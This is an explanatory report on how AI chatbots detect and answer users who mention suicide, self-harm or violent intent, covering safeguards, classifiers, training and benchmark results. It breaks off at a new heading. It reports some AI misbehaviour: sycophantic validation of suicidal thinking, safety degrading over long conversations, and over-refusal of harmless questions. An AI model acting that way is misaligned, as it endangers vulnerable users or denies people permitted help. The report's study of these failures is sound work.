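# How chatbots handle suicide, self-harm and violent intent

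## What the safeguards are and the terms used to describe them

An assistant is a general-purpose chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, together with the product around it. Some users write that they want to die or have been hurting themselves. Others, probably far fewer, write about injuring or killing somebody else. The companies have safeguards for both situations. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) sort them into layers in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI. The model layer is what training teaches the model to do. The product layer is what appears on the screen, such as a helpline banner. The policy layer is the company's rules, plus the people and software that enforce them.

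Companies look for suicide risk and violent intent in the same way, by using software to scan what people type, but the two should lead to very different responses. Someone who is thinking about suicide needs care, and Saltz and Leibowicz report that many people hide such thoughts because they fear being hospitalized against their will. When someone means to attack another person, the possible victim may need protection but isn't in the conversation to ask for it. A central question is whether one detection system can serve both purposes without treating distressed people as suspects or reporting innocent people to the police.

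### One message, step by step

Suppose someone types "I can't do this any more" into ChatGPT at two in the morning.

The model is the neural network that reads the conversation so far and writes the reply. If the earlier messages were about a dissertation, a sensible reply is to suggest taking a break and planning a smaller chapter. If they were about a funeral and weeks without sleep, the model's training should steer it towards sympathy and crisis resources, meaning helplines, text lines and emergency numbers. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), ChatGPT points people to the 988 line in the US, Samaritans in the UK and an international directory elsewhere. OpenAI wrote in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that it trains the model to refuse to help with instructions, tactics or planning for violence, while still discussing violence as fact or history.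 A reply that withholds the dangerous part of a request and helps with the rest is called a safe completion.

*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes safety summaries, which are short factual notes that carry a serious concern from one conversation to later ones and expire after a limited time. OpenAI uses the same kind of note for suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

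Training does not always keep a chatbot's responses safe. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken over very long exchanges. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations in which users developed false beliefs with a chatbot's encouragement. Many of those users also talked about suicide, self-harm or violence. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56.4% of suicidal statements, but discouraged violence after only 16.7% of violent statements. These conversations had already gone badly, so the percentages don't show how chatbots respond in ordinary use, but they do show why companies don't rely on the model alone.

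A classifier, which is a separate and usually smaller model, also scores the text for a category of risk, such as self-harm. The company picks a threshold, and a score above it raises a flag. Besides classifiers, OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists reasoning models, blocklists, user reports and hash-matching as detection methods. Hash-matching compares content with digital fingerprints of known material.

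The effect of a flag depends on the company and the risk. On Claude, a flag from the suicide and self-harm classifier brings up a crisis banner. Saltz and Leibowicz found in early 2026 that Gemini gave crisis resources and did not continue the conversation when a prompt looked very likely to concern suicide or self-harm. Meta gives developers a classifier, Llama Guard, and lets them decide whether to block anything. ChatGPT blocks some replies and can move a sensitive conversation to a safer model. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat when a user keeps fixating on hurting someone (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026).

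Ending the chat, for example, may suit one risk and not the other. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off a person in a suicidal crisis amounts to abandoning them and may do harm. But according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, complain in their lawsuit that OpenAI told the model not to quit such conversations.

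Some flags go to a human reviewer. At OpenAI, trained reviewers read the flagged exchange and the conversation around it, and look for patterns in the account over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case to a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria. Users can appeal against a ban. But the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of ChatGPT messages.

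The last and rarest step is to contact someone outside the company. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may alert the parent to possible signs of acute distress, without sharing the conversation. In April 2026 it announced a similar feature for adults, who can name a trusted contact in advance. Much the same software handles self-harm and threats to others, but the two differ in whether the company contacts the police. OpenAI does so when reviewers see an imminent and credible risk to other people. Such a report, made on the company's own initiative, is called a referral. In August 2025 OpenAI said that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, and in early 2026 Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that did.

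### What the systems are looking for

Suicidal ideation means thinking about killing oneself. It ranges from a passing wish to be dead, through active thoughts of suicide, to a plan with intent to act on it. Clinicians often place a patient on that range with the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a structured set of questions. Saltz and Leibowicz stress that people move along the range in both directions, sometimes within a single conversation. A detector that sorts people into "suicidal" and "not suicidal" therefore leaves out much of this variation.

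Self-harm is deliberate injury to oneself, with or without the wish to die. Many people injure themselves to relieve unbearable feelings, without intending to die, and clinicians treat this as a distinct behaviour that needs somewhat different help. But this kind of self-harm and suicidal behaviour often occur together, and past self-harm is among the strongest predictors of later suicide. Companies tend to put suicide and self-harm in one category because an assistant usually has no information about past self-harm unless the user mentions it, and because software is poor at identifying a person's intent from text.

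Violent intent is a real aim to injure or kill someone else. Anger, fantasy, fiction or curiosity alone doesn't qualify. Professionals who judge whether a person is moving towards violence call their work threat assessment, and they consider behaviour as well as words. A chatbot company has little to go on beyond the user's words and some account history.

Each of these shades into something harmless, or at least into something different. The messages below are invented.

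| | Possible real case | Venting | Fiction | Research | Worry about someone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal ideation | "I've decided I won't be here after the weekend." | "Two more exams. I want to die." | "Help me with the scene where Anna's brother finds her note." | "Why do suicide rates rise in spring?" | "My flatmate says we'd all be better off without her." |
| Self-harm | "I hurt myself again last night and I can't tell Mum." | "I could kick myself for sending that email." | "My narrator hides her scars from her sister. Does this paragraph work?" | "How do school nurses find out that a pupil self-harms?" | "I saw marks on my son's arm. How do I bring it up?" |
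| Violent intent | "He gets home at six tomorrow and I'm going to make him pay. I mean it." | "I'll murder my landlord if the rent goes up again." | "In chapter nine the nurse turns out to be the killer." | "What warning signs did past school shooters show?" | "My friend's ex keeps saying he'll shoot her." |

Some of these cases are easy to judge, such as the landlord, who is almost certainly safe. But a worried teacher, a novelist and a teenager planning an attack could all send the question about school shooters in exactly the same words, and they could be told apart only by the rest of the conversation. In the last column, the danger may be real and a classifier may correctly flag it, but the person typing is trying to help. A crisis banner does that user no harm and may be useful, but a ban, or a police report that names the user as the threat, would be a bad mistake.

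### How to describe a detector's mistakes

Most of the vocabulary comes from medical testing. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a classifier flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it doesn't flag. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, so the classifier catches more people in danger but also flags more people who are angry but harmless. In August 2025 OpenAI admitted that some content had slipped past its blocks, usually because a classifier had underestimated its severity, and said that it was adjusting its thresholds.

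A reviewer looking at a flagged conversation wants to know how likely it is to be a real case. This is measured by positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are real. (Machine-learning researchers call it precision, and they call sensitivity recall.) It depends heavily on the base rate, the share of users or conversations in which the risk is present. If the base rate is tiny, harmless conversations outnumber real cases so heavily that even a small error rate among them produces many false flags. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Violent intent is probably rarer than suicidal ideation, which would make the problem worse for violence, where a false flag can lead to a police visit.

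The word "real" is also ambiguous, because a flag can be right about what someone is thinking and still predict poorly what they will do. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who said that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years. Poor prediction matters less for suicidal ideation, because the thought itself is reason enough to offer help. A referral to the police is harder to justify without some forecast that the person will act.

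### How many people this concerns

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which also describes new training. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. Unlike the figure for messages, the figure for users leaves out people who only hint, and people who wish they were dead but mention no plan or intent, so the number who bring up suicidal thoughts of any kind should be higher.

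To get these numbers, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, reviewed its definitions with outside experts and estimated how often real conversations matched them. It called this an initial analysis and warned that the estimates could change materially as its definitions and methods developed. OpenAI gave no error rates for the measurement, and because these conversations are rare, even a low rate of false positives could again distort the estimate. If its detector wrongly counted one harmless user in a thousand, most of that 0.15% would be mistakes. If it missed many people who write about suicide indirectly, the true share would be larger. The figure is best read as a rough order of magnitude.

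Even so, Platformer calculated that this small share came to 1.2 million people a week, since ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. By December 2026 OpenAI was reporting over 1.2 billion weekly users, according to a Bloomberg story relayed by the Chinese technology site DoNews in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. The same share would now come to about 1.8 million, though that share is more than a year old and may have changed. User counts can also include the same person more than once, because OpenAI concedes in its own research that multiple accounts, devices and cookies can lead to double counting, as Radar Digital noted in *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*.

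For comparison, Platformer cites a figure of 12.6% for Americans aged 18 to 25 who had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because this one covers young Americans over a year and the ChatGPT one covers users everywhere over a week. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that most people with such thoughts don't state them explicitly to ChatGPT in any given week.

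No company appears to have published a comparable figure for violent intent. OpenAI's October 2025 estimates also covered psychosis and mania, and emotional reliance on the chatbot, but not harm to others. The closest figure is the number of referrals OpenAI made to law enforcement, which was more than 200 between July and September 2026. Rijo points out that the company did not say how many users or conversations these came from, which countries they went to or how many led to an arrest. Referrals are also a poor substitute for a base rate, because they count only the cases that got through every earlier step, and the total would rise if OpenAI relaxed its criteria, even if users' behavior stayed the same.

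Government requests for user data don't fill the gap either. In *Trust & transparency*, OpenAI reports 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, but in those cases the authorities approached the company, and OpenAI doesn't break down the total by type of danger. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering violence prevention in the second half of 2026, but hasn't committed to publishing any particular number in it.

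## How assistants are trained to answer people who mention suicide or self-harm

Companies take much of their idea of a good reply from clinicians and crisis lines. Some crisis lines use a framework called QPR (question, persuade, refer). Someone trained in it asks a person directly whether they are thinking of hurting themselves and whether they have a plan, persuades them to accept help and tells them where to find it. Members of the public can learn QPR. Saltz and Leibowicz report that one person they consulted wondered whether chatbots could play the same role, rather than serve as an emergency service.

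### What clinicians would want from a reply

For a 2025 study by Santos and colleagues, which Saltz and Leibowicz summarise, four licensed mental health professionals said that in a crisis a chatbot should acknowledge the risk in plain words, express concern, encourage the person to seek help, name a specific resource and invite them to keep talking.

Clinicians also try to find out how urgent the danger is, usually by asking, because someone who sometimes wishes they were dead needs a different conversation from someone who has a plan for tonight. They also try to limit the person's access to any means of suicide, since easy access makes people more likely to act on suicidal thoughts. An assistant that supplied information about methods would undermine that effort.

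An assistant that asks about suicide or self-harm also needs to follow up on the answer. *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026) compared ten intake interviews by a language model with six by clinicians, a tiny sample. The model identified a safety concern in nine of its ten interviews, a higher rate than the clinicians, but in six it changed the subject without acknowledging the patient's disclosure. Once, a patient said they got tired of everything but weren't going to do anything, and the model then asked about concentration. A clinician whose patient gave a similarly dismissive answer kept asking for six turns, and asked again when the patient found it hard to explain.

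### Why a refusal or a phone number can fail someone

A helpline number is of little use to someone who won't call because they fear a police visit or a forced hospital stay. Clinicians prefer a "warm handoff", in which one provider personally connects the patient to the next. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research finding that this worked significantly better than an electronic referral for adolescents with depression and anxiety. They also point out that "call 988" is not a safety plan, which is a document that patient and clinician write together, covering warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and how to make the means of suicide harder to reach.

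A flat refusal can be worse, since the person has just shared something very hard to say. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, gave eight models social media posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including 1,504 from a Reddit support forum. A separate model graded the replies for 29 possible faults, such as ignoring the person's distress or agreeing with a harmful belief. Without special instructions, a small model called Phi-4-mini refused or deflected between 21% and 28% of the posts, depending on the dataset, while most of the others almost never did. But models that engaged could still reply badly. On the Reddit posts, between 18% and 64% of each model's replies had at least one fault, and the main problem was inattention to what the person had written.

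To study why models refuse, the researchers also compared a model's internal activity on ordinary harmful requests with its activity on harmless ones, leaving out anything about suicide. They treated the difference as a "refusal direction". Their results suggest that models may refuse suicidal disclosures through this mechanism, as if the person were asking for help with a crime. When the researchers suppressed the refusal direction in two models, the models engaged more, but their replies weren't reliably safer and some got riskier. Telling the models that a post concerned suicide had a similar effect.

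A protocol developed with clinicians, which set out how to respond at three levels of concern, did reduce both refusals and faults. I wouldn't apply the percentages to ChatGPT or Claude, because the posts weren't chatbot conversations and the grader was a language model.

 The comparison between remedies is more useful: a model that has stopped refusing still has to learn what to say.

### The written rules

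The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's public rulebook for its models, tells the assistant to acknowledge the user's feelings, avoid judgement and empty reassurance, offer crisis resources where appropriate and "never change or quit the conversation". The assistant should take the same care when a user only hints at suicide, for instance by writing that everyone would be better off if the user went away for good.

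OpenAI's rulebook includes sample replies to a user who says they might kill themselves, and it marks three of them as violations. In one, the assistant says it is not a therapist and gives a hotline number. In another, it says that life has many great things in it, and in the third it changes the subject. The approved reply acknowledges the user's pain, suggests contacting someone they trust and gives crisis numbers. It doesn't ask any questions, so a clinician might fault it for not finding out whether the user has a plan. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* describes extra care for users under 18 around self-harm and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret.

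Anthropic puts more weight on Claude's general character. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values, knowledge and wisdom that the company wants Claude to have, while supplementary guidelines cover specific matters such as medical advice. Anthropic's most concrete public rules on suicide are in the system prompt, the instructions that Claude reads before each conversation in Anthropic's own apps. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, tells Claude to put a distressed person's wellbeing ahead of completing the task. It also tells Claude not to echo painful feelings in a way that amplifies them, or promise that a helpline is confidential or won't involve the authorities.

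Contrary to QPR, Anthropic instructs Claude in the prompt to "avoid asking safety assessment questions" if it suspects a mental health crisis, and instead to express concern directly and offer resources. Anthropic gives no reason there. A plausible one is that a chatbot can't do much with the answers, and that a checklist of questions may feel like an interrogation to someone afraid of being hospitalised. Clinicians also disagree about formal risk assessment, because it can badly underestimate the danger someone is in or lead to unwanted treatment. But without asking, it is hard to know whether someone needs emergency help.

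Actual replies don't always match these documents. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), a simulated teenage girl opened by saying that everyone would be better off without her. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 both asked directly about suicidal intent in their first reply. QPR recommends asking this directly, but OpenAI's sample reply leaves the question out and Anthropic's later prompt for Opus 5 discourages it.

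### How training turns the rules into behaviour

A company can change a system prompt without retraining the model. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, had got worse in some ways at discussing suicide and self-harm, and that updates to the prompt had largely fixed this. Those updates cover only Anthropic's own apps. A company that builds a product on the same model writes its own prompt and may leave those instructions out.

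More lasting changes come from training. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good replies. Anthropic says it determines which replies are good using feedback from people about how Claude should act and material the company generates from its own view of Claude's ideal character. In-house experts advise on sensitive conversations. *Building safeguards for Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) adds that the company passes on advice from ThroughLine, which runs a network of crisis services, partly so that Claude doesn't refuse to engage or misread what a user means.

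OpenAI has published more detail about safe completion, its replacement for training a model either to comply or to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages. In the first, a reasoning model receives a request with the relevant safety policy and writes out its reasoning and an answer. A second model discards unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the new model on the remaining examples with the policy text removed, so that it learns to apply the policy without seeing it. The model learns to choose between a direct answer, a partial answer within safe limits, and a refusal that explains itself and offers an alternative.

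The second stage is reinforcement learning with two scores, each between 0 and 1. One is for helpfulness (*h*) and the other for safety (*s*), and the reward is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

To illustrate with invented scores, suppose a distressed user asks about a suicide method. A detailed answer might get 0.9 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A curt refusal might get 0.2 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.2. A reply that withholds the method, responds to the distress and offers to keep talking might get 0.8 and 1, for a reward of 0.8. This last reply can score high on helpfulness because Yuan and colleagues count support for the user's underlying wellbeing as helpful, even when the model doesn't do what the user asked.

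The paper's evidence comes from about 9,000 prompts on subjects such as crime, erotic content, hate speech and private data, with no separate results for suicide. The scores also depend heavily on the policy behind them. Under the paper's crime policy, the model should politely refuse and disengage when a user states a clear intent to cause harm, whereas under the *Model Spec* it should stay in the conversation when a user states an intent to die. *ALTSTEER* (2026), by other researchers working on the same problem, keeps the model's refusals but steers their wording towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

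### OpenAI's October 2025 update

In October 2025, OpenAI announced the largest published effort to train assistants to give these replies. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners took part, from a pool of nearly 300 clinicians who had practised in 60 countries. They wrote ideal replies, rated the safety of replies from different models and advised on the approach. OpenAI also used its guides to sensitive conversations, which it calls taxonomies, to teach the model which replies are desirable and to measure the results.

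OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of its desired behaviour became 65% to 80% less common across several mental health areas. For suicide and self-harm, they were 65% less common than with the version of GPT-5 released that August. These are relative reductions, and OpenAI didn't publish how often poor replies occurred in ordinary use, before or after. A 65% fall could mean going from 20 poor replies in a hundred to seven, or from two to fewer than one.

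As a more independent check, clinicians reviewed 630 replies from difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm and found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o, an older one. In OpenAI's automated tests of hard cases, the new model scored 91% for compliance, compared with 77% for the earlier GPT-5.

But the clinicians didn't always agree on what counted as a good reply. OpenAI reports agreement of 71% to 77%, so on roughly a quarter of judgements one expert approved of a reply and another didn't. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time. The improvement can still be real, since a model can move away from replies that nearly everyone dislikes. However, a score of 91% measures compliance with OpenAI's version of good practice, and some clinicians would have set a different standard.

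### Hard cases

Assistants can give a novelist a lot of help with a scene about a suicide, because the scene depends on the characters and the people left behind, and rarely needs an accurate method. Anthropic says in its suicide and self-harm protocol that it shows crisis resources even for fiction centred on these themes. That will annoy some writers, but the inconvenience is small, and some people write about themselves through a fictional character.

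Researchers and students more often run into over-refusal, in which the assistant declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. In a 2025 RAND study that Saltz and Leibowicz describe, Gemini wouldn't say how many people die by suicide in the United States each year, and ChatGPT wouldn't recommend online resources for someone having suicidal thoughts. The second refusal is hard to defend on safety grounds. Anthropic now tells Claude to answer informational questions and end with a short note offering to help find support if the subject is personal.

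Questions from a bereaved parent are harder to handle. If a mother asks whether she should have seen her son's suicide coming, the assistant can acknowledge her loss and say truthfully that even professionals predict suicide poorly. If she asks a medical question about how he died, she may want to know whether he suffered. Yet Anthropic's prompt instructs Claude to withhold information that could be used for self-harm from anyone who has mentioned distress or a difficult experience, which, read literally, includes her. A careful assistant could talk with her about what she fears and suggest that she ask the doctor or coroner who handled the death.

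When a user asks how to help a friend who may be suicidal, the assistant can teach the steps of QPR: ask the friend directly about suicide, listen, and help them reach support. The "friend" is sometimes the user. In either case, the assistant can leave out details of methods, which neither a worried friend nor a suicidal person needs, and can ask how the user is coping without accusing them of anything.

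Some people have lived with suicidal thoughts for years and have no plan to act on them. If an assistant answers every mention with the same list of hotline numbers, they may stop mentioning the thoughts. At the lowest level of the clinicians' protocol that Goel and colleagues tested, the response should be empathetic and avoid unnecessary escalation. The assistant still has to notice changes such as a new loss or the first sign of a plan.

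The last case is a factual question that would be harmless on its own. In one *Model Spec* example, a user who has lost their job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy an ordinary household item that could be used for suicide. OpenAI counts it as a violation to sympathise and then name some shops, and says the assistant should respond to the possible danger instead. This reverses OpenAI's usual advice for unclear requests, which is to assume good intentions and help. Some users who only wanted the item will be puzzled or offended, but it would be far worse to help a suicidal user find it. The rule works only if the model connects the question with what came before. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that assesses technology for children, found that Claude tends to do this within a conversation, and OpenAI's safety summaries are meant to help its models do it between conversations.

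### Why the training weakens in long conversations

In August 2025 OpenAI said that parts of ChatGPT's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows longer. For example, it said, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that goes against its safeguards. The company did not fully explain why this happens.

Part of the reason is probably that a model writes each reply by continuing the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. If those have drifted, the model tends to stay consistent with them. Anthropic tests for this by giving a new model a real conversation that an older Claude model handled, sometimes badly, and having it continue as if the earlier replies were its own. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1, so training can evidently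 reduce the problem.

Common Sense Media's 2025 assessment, which Saltz and Leibowicz cite, found that chatbots treated messages too much in isolation and so missed warning signs that built up gradually. A model's replies can also become colder, as well as more compliant. A study by Judd and colleagues found that one open model, OLMo-2-32b, became less likely to invite further conversation as users gave more signals of suicide risk, which is when a clinician would want it to keep the person talking.

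Developers train models partly on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreeable replies highly, so models learn to go along with the user, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. This is especially dangerous when a user says that their family would be better off without them, because agreement can confirm the belief that is putting them in danger. A skilled therapist accepts that the person feels like a burden and gently questions whether they are one. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* reports that in simulated conversations, Grok 4.3 gave crisis lines while also validating the suicidal thinking, so a check for a phone number alone would have passed its replies.

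Training a model to be less sycophantic can make it push back too much. Anthropic tested whether its models could correct course in older conversations where Claude may have been sycophantic. Haiku 4.5 did so 37% of the time and Opus 4.5 did so 10% of the time. Anthropic attributes the gap to training Haiku to push back more. Testers sometimes found this pushback excessive, and a person in crisis may end the conversation if they feel argued with.

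OpenAI built a test set of long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong, and estimated in October 2025 that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in longer exchanges. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes newer tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. When a conversation runs long, Anthropic can attach a reminder to the user's message to help Claude keep to its instructions.

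### How much to withhold

Hardly anyone argues that an assistant should tell a suicidal person how to die, but people disagree about what else it should withhold. Supporters of harm reduction point out that some people will keep having urges to hurt themselves, and want the assistant to help them stay as safe as possible in the meantime. Supporters of strict withholding worry that even well-meant details can do harm when the assistant knows so little about the reader.

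Clinical practice and Anthropic's rules for Claude conflict on safety planning. A clinician can discuss the particular dangers in a patient's home, because vague advice is easy to ignore. Anthropic forbids Claude to name any method, even to tell someone what to remove, since the mention might trigger them. The strict rule seems right for a chatbot because Claude, unlike a clinician, can't watch how the person reacts or follow up next week. It can still suggest that the user ask a relative or a crisis counsellor to help make the home safer. Looser rules are also a worry, since the RAND researchers found in 2025 that ChatGPT and Claude sometimes directly answered questions about how lethal different methods were.

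The case for strictness is weaker for advice on coping with urges to self-harm. Dialectical behaviour therapy, which has some of the strongest evidence for reducing self-harm and suicide attempts, teaches skills that include changes of temperature, intense exercise, paced breathing and muscle relaxation. Anthropic bars Claude from suggesting techniques based on physical discomfort or sensory shock, including cold water, on the grounds that they reinforce self-destructive behaviour. The evidence is for the therapy as a whole, so it doesn't prove that cold water is safe when a chatbot recommends it to a stranger. But the ban excludes a technique that therapists teach, and a user who learned it in treatment may be confused when Claude won't discuss it. The ban still allows breathing exercises and the grounding exercises that ChatGPT offers, in which users name things they can see, touch and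 hear.

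## How assistants perform in tests of suicide and self-harm conversations

Most leading assistants notice when a user writes openly about suicide, and they seldom reply with anything plainly dangerous. They are weaker at the next steps, such as finding out how urgent the danger is or naming the right source of help. Several research groups reached roughly this result in 2026, using different conversations and scoring methods. However, nearly all the conversations were invented, and scores depend heavily on the kind of test.

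### The kinds of test

The simplest test sends a model a single message and grades the reply. A company can do this cheaply for every new model, and it shows well enough whether the model gives out dangerous information or refuses harmless questions. It reveals little about conversations in which the danger becomes clear only gradually. When Anthropic sent its models single messages that were clearly risky, Claude Opus 4.5 and the older Opus 4.1 did almost equally well, responding appropriately 98.6% and 97.2% of the time. In conversations of several turns, where Anthropic also checked whether Claude asked clarifying questions and offered resources without being overbearing, Opus 4.5 scored 86% and Opus 4.1 scored 56%. Common Sense Media's 2025 assessment of several chatbots also found that they did somewhat better on single explicit prompts than in long conversations like those teenagers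 really have.

Longer tests need someone to play the user. Some researchers write the user's messages in advance, so every model gets the same ones, but the messages can't respond to what the assistant says. Others have a second language model improvise the user's messages. This simulated user can express frustration or turn down help, but may not behave much like a person in distress. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes early simulated users that wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. The researchers told the simulator to match its writing style to the character and to end the conversation once it expected no more useful replies. Many of the simulated users then left, apparently in frustration.

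Anthropic tests whether a new model can rescue a conversation that an older one handled badly. The test starts from real messages that users shared through the feedback button, and these users aren't a random sample of people in distress. A model that recovers poorly from an older model's mistakes might still rarely make such mistakes itself.

Only an audit of real users' conversations can show how often assistants reply badly in ordinary use. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated from such conversations that poor replies about suicide and self-harm had become 65% less common. Outsiders can't normally repeat such an audit, because the conversations are private. These audits also leave out any relevant conversations that the auditors' software fails to detect.

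### Recognising a crisis without following through

The most detailed of the 2026 tests is *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training and testing AI models. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of its 718 English conversations. The user sends one message in 299 of them and exactly three in nearly all the others. The conversations cover 23 kinds of situation, including suicidal thoughts, planning, the time after an attempt, self-harm without suicidal intent, psychosis and eating disorders. The model under test writes every reply, but only the last one counts towards its score.

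Each conversation has its own checklist of 6 to 20 criteria. A small Google model drafted most of the checklists from the clinicians' notes. The clinicians then reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria, added 1,731 of their own and gave each one a weight from 1 to 20 for its importance in that conversation. The score is a simple fraction:

*score* = (total weight of the criteria met) ÷ (total weight of all the criteria)

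Suppose recognising the crisis is worth 15 points, naming a crisis line 10 and a compassionate tone 5. A compassionate reply that recognises the crisis but names no crisis line gets 20 out of 30, or 67%.

Rein and colleagues tested 25 models, three times each. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 came first with 88.4%, and the median model scored 71.4%. Llama 4 Maverick, an older Meta model, came last with 41.2%, largely because it often failed to recognize a crisis. The clinicians' sample replies scored 98.7%, but the clinicians wrote them with the checklist in front of them and started most of them from a model's draft. Their score therefore shows that a reply can meet the criteria, but not how a clinician would score in a live chat.

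The models did well at avoiding harm and much less well at taking action:

| What the criteria cover | Median model | Best model on that measure |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognising the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Resources the user can act on | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
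| Safety disclaimers | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The low figure for disclaimers matters less than it seems, because the instructions for drafting the checklists required a disclaimer criterion for every conversation, whether or not a clinician would have thought of it, and the clinicians agreed poorly about when a reply had met it. De-escalation is a more serious weakness. Several models passed more than 85% of the criteria for compassion but fewer than half of those for de-escalation.

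In the best-known result, which pools all models and runs, models met every criterion for recognising the crisis in 36,337 conversations. In 12,824 of these (35.3%), they still missed at least one resource action that the clinicians had specified, such as naming a particular crisis service. This rate was 15.9% for the strongest model and 69.6% for the weakest.

About a third of the replies to recognised crises failed, but most of these still offered some route to human help. Rein and colleagues examined a random 200 of the failures and found that only 5.5% offered no route, equivalent to about 2% of the recognised crises, while 77% named a crisis line or an emergency service. Most of the failures were incomplete or generic guidance. In about a fifth of the longer conversations, an earlier reply had offered a route and the final one left it out. The scoring counts that as a failure, although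 a real user could scroll up to the earlier reply.

In *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, published in TIME on 9 October, Nix (2026) reported that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer users to resources. Nix was probably describing DistressBench, since the finding and the month match. If so, TIME overstated the finding, because most of the failed replies did refer the user somewhere.

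To find out why models leave these things out, Rein and colleagues showed 22 of them one of their own failed replies next to a reply that met the missed criterion, without saying which was which, and asked which was the better message to send. They also showed the models the criterion and asked which reply met it. In cases that made up 85% of the lost weight, the model could identify the reply that met the criterion but hadn't judged it the better message. Cases where the model couldn't tell the two apart made up only 4.1%. For the missed resource criteria, the models explicitly defended the omission in 39.4% of cases. So the problem looks more like a different idea of what a good reply contains than a missing skill. Training could change that if clinicians and companies agreed on the standard.

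Two other results are worrying. The models' average score barely changed with urgency, from 70.0% when the user was planning to harm themselves to 71.9% when the user was already acting. One model also returned nothing in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of a safety filter, and a benchmark that rewards refusal would have counted each of these empty responses as a success. It returned nothing in 34.2% of the conversations that followed a pattern of escalation, but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide.

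### How far to trust the scores

Having clinicians read tens of thousands of conversations would be too expensive, so language models do most of the grading. DistressBench uses the majority verdict of three models. Rein and colleagues chose this panel from 455 possible ones by comparing their verdicts with those of three clinicians on 75 conversations. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The panel's agreement with the individual clinicians was 0.73, compared with 0.64 among the clinicians themselves. A panel of three averages out some of the noise in a single person's judgement, so its higher score doesn't mean it is more expert than the clinicians. A panel made up entirely of other models ranked the 25 assistants in nearly the same order.

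One of the three graders is Llama 4 Maverick, which ranked last as an assistant. It may still be a usable grader, because checking a reply against a written criterion is much easier than noticing a crisis that nobody has pointed out.

The graders agree with clinicians about individual criteria, but Rein and colleagues concede that they have little evidence that the total score matches a clinician's overall opinion of a reply. Longer replies also tend to score higher. Muse Spark 1.2 typically wrote 747 words, compared with 320 for the median model, and a statistical adjustment for length moves it from first place to seventh. The adjustment may be too harsh, because naming a crisis line or setting out a safety plan takes words. But 747 words is a lot to read during a crisis, and the scoring doesn't penalize length.

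The test is also poor evidence about long conversations. Models scored lower when the user sent several messages (68.5%) than when the user sent one (74.2%), but the longer conversations may simply have been harder. Rein and colleagues had clinicians label conversations turn by turn to find where they go wrong, but the clinicians' agreement was close to chance (about 0.03), and the researchers withdrew the analysis. In a separate exercise, people trained to provoke failures held 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each with one small Gemini model. Eighteen of the conversations had at least one recorded violation, most often sycophancy.

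### When the user can answer back

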